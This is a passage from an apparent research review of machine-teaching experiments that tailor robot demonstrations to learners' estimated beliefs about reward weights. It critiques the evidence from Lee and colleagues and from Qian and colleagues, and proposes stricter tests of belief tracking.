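Unlike the open-loop group, the full-loop group practiced predicting, saw the right answer after each mistake, and received further lessons based on their answers. Lee and colleagues conclude that tailoring the lessons matters, but comparing the full and partial loops tests that claim better, since both included questions and corrections. That difference, 0.24 against 0.29, was not significant, and in the delivery task the two groups' scores were almost identical. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that the full loop works as a whole, but weak evidence that tracking beliefs contributes to the result.

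Because answering questions also teaches people, the final scores of the partial-loop and full-loop groups do not show how much participants learned from the demonstrations alone. A participant might have misunderstood every demonstration and worked out the trade-off from the corrections. Researchers who want to measure what people learn from demonstrations should hold all questions until the end, as in the open-loop group. Asking questions during teaching lets researchers track a person's beliefs over time, but each question may change those beliefs.

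Withholding the correct answers reduces this problem, and asking every group the same number of questions keeps it from favoring one group. *PPS* (Qian, Huang and Unhelkar, 2024) did both in an experiment with 30 students. Participants first learned how a simulated robot behaved. The researchers then told them that a software update might have changed its behavior, and showed them six examples of the new behavior with six questions in between. A program chose the examples, but adapted them to the participant's answers for only half of the students.

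The students with personalized examples were better at identifying and ranking the robot's goals, scoring 86% against 71% in a navigation task and 88% against 77% in a rescue task. They also did better at predicting single actions and choosing their own action alongside the robot, but the researchers report a significant improvement only for questions about goals. This comparison is more direct evidence for tailoring than the one with the open loop, but the sample was small. The personalized examples were also more varied, so variety may have helped more than the match with each person's beliefs.

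A stricter test would give each person in the control group a lesson the program had chosen for someone else. Both groups would then see equally varied examples and answer the same number of questions, but only the treatment group's lessons would be based on their own answers. If the control group learned just as much, the program's estimates of people's beliefs would not be helping them learn.

Work from 2025 has not settled this question. Narayan used the particle filter to prepare one fixed lesson for all participants, so their answers did not affect what they saw. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein present a method for Bayesian viewers in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), but leave tests with people to future work.

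### Wrong answers from people who know the weights

The update rule also assumes that a wrong answer comes from a wrong belief about the weights. Three participants might all predict the four-step detour for different reasons. One thinks the mud penalty is 10. Another knows it is 3 but miscounts the detour as two steps. The third has no penalty in mind and is repeating the detour from the first demonstration. The program makes the same update for all three and shows each of them the robot walking through mud again.

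The first participant needs this demonstration. The second already knows what it teaches and would gain more from practice in counting steps. The third may just copy the new route next time. Lee thinks the harder skateboard task may have encouraged this kind of copying. The corrections may still help all three, so a lesson can work well even when the program has wrongly inferred why someone made a mistake.

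A further experiment by Lee shows how large people's errors can be when they can see the weights. One group received the numerical weights but no demonstrations or practice. Another received the weights and the full-loop lessons. Both groups could see the weights on every page, including during the final test.

| Group | Delivery regret | Skateboard regret |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 0.25 | 1.07 |
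| Full-loop lessons only | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Weights and full-loop lessons | 0.12 | 0.32 |

In the skateboard task, people given only the weights lost more than three times as much reward as people given the weights and the lessons. Both groups had the weights, so the lessons must have taught something else, such as how to find good routes, when fetching the skateboard is worthwhile, or just how to enter an answer. A program that interpreted the weights-only group's mistakes as wrong beliefs about the weights would have been wrong about many of them. People in that group also found their lesson more usable than the other groups found theirs, so they may not have noticed how much they were missing.

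People's guesses at the weights support the same conclusion. In the skateboard task, 54% of the full-loop group guessed the signs of all the weights correctly, compared with 55% of the open-loop group, even though the full-loop group had about half the regret. In the delivery task, the figures were 59% and 52%. Signs are a crude measure, but if the lessons had worked mainly by correcting beliefs about the weights, the full-loop group should have done clearly better at guessing them in the skateboard task.

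Qian and colleagues ran the most direct test of belief tracking in a preliminary experiment. They gave 33 online participants a short description of a robot's objective, such as going to the closest door except door 4. Participants then answered 12 questions about the robot's next action in each of two tasks. A program used only these answers to try to identify which policy, from a list of possible ones, each person had read about.

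| Task | Policies on the list | Average correct answers | Identified exactly | Identified a very similar policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 24 | 9.09 of 12 | 12 of 33 | 7 of 33 |
| Navigation | 32 | 5.97 of 12 | 2 of 33 | 12 of 33 |

Picking a policy at random would identify about one person's policy exactly in each task, so the program's exact matches for navigation were barely better than guessing. With simulated users, who always answered according to their beliefs, the same program got close to the truth after only about three four-question quizzes. Real people got half of the navigation questions wrong even after reading the objective. Some may not have paid attention, in which case the program could have been right about what they believed. Others may have known where the robot was going but not which move it would make first, because the robot also followed a fixed order of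 preference among moves, such as driving forward before turning.

Qian and colleagues do allow for people who misunderstand an example. Their program estimates a probability of comprehension, c, and mixes two possibilities after each example:

new belief = c × (belief if the person understood) + (1 − c) × (old belief)

Suppose mud penalties of 3 and 10 are equally plausible, and the delivery robot then walks through mud to avoid a four-step detour. A participant who understands the demonstration should rule out 10. The program starts with c at 0.5, so its estimate for 3 rises only to 75%. It later sets c to the share of questions the person has answered correctly. Its estimates then change less for people who do badly, but it still treats a poor planner as someone who doesn't take in the examples.

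Asking a second question before changing the lesson would help with careless mistakes. For example, the program might assign a 70% chance that a participant believes the penalty is 3 and a 30% chance that they believe it is 10. If people slip on a fifth of questions, wrongly predicting the four-step detour once raises the chance of 10 to 63%. A second wrong prediction on a similar map raises it to 87%, while a correct one returns it to 30%. This works only if slips are independent, so it doesn't help with habitual planning errors.

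Researchers could also check the estimate during teaching by having the program predict each answer before the participant gives it. If these predictions are no better than ones that assume the participant copies the most similar demonstration, researchers have no good grounds for claiming that the program's estimate matches the weights the participant has in mind. Lee and colleagues do not report such a check, although their program collects the answers needed for it.
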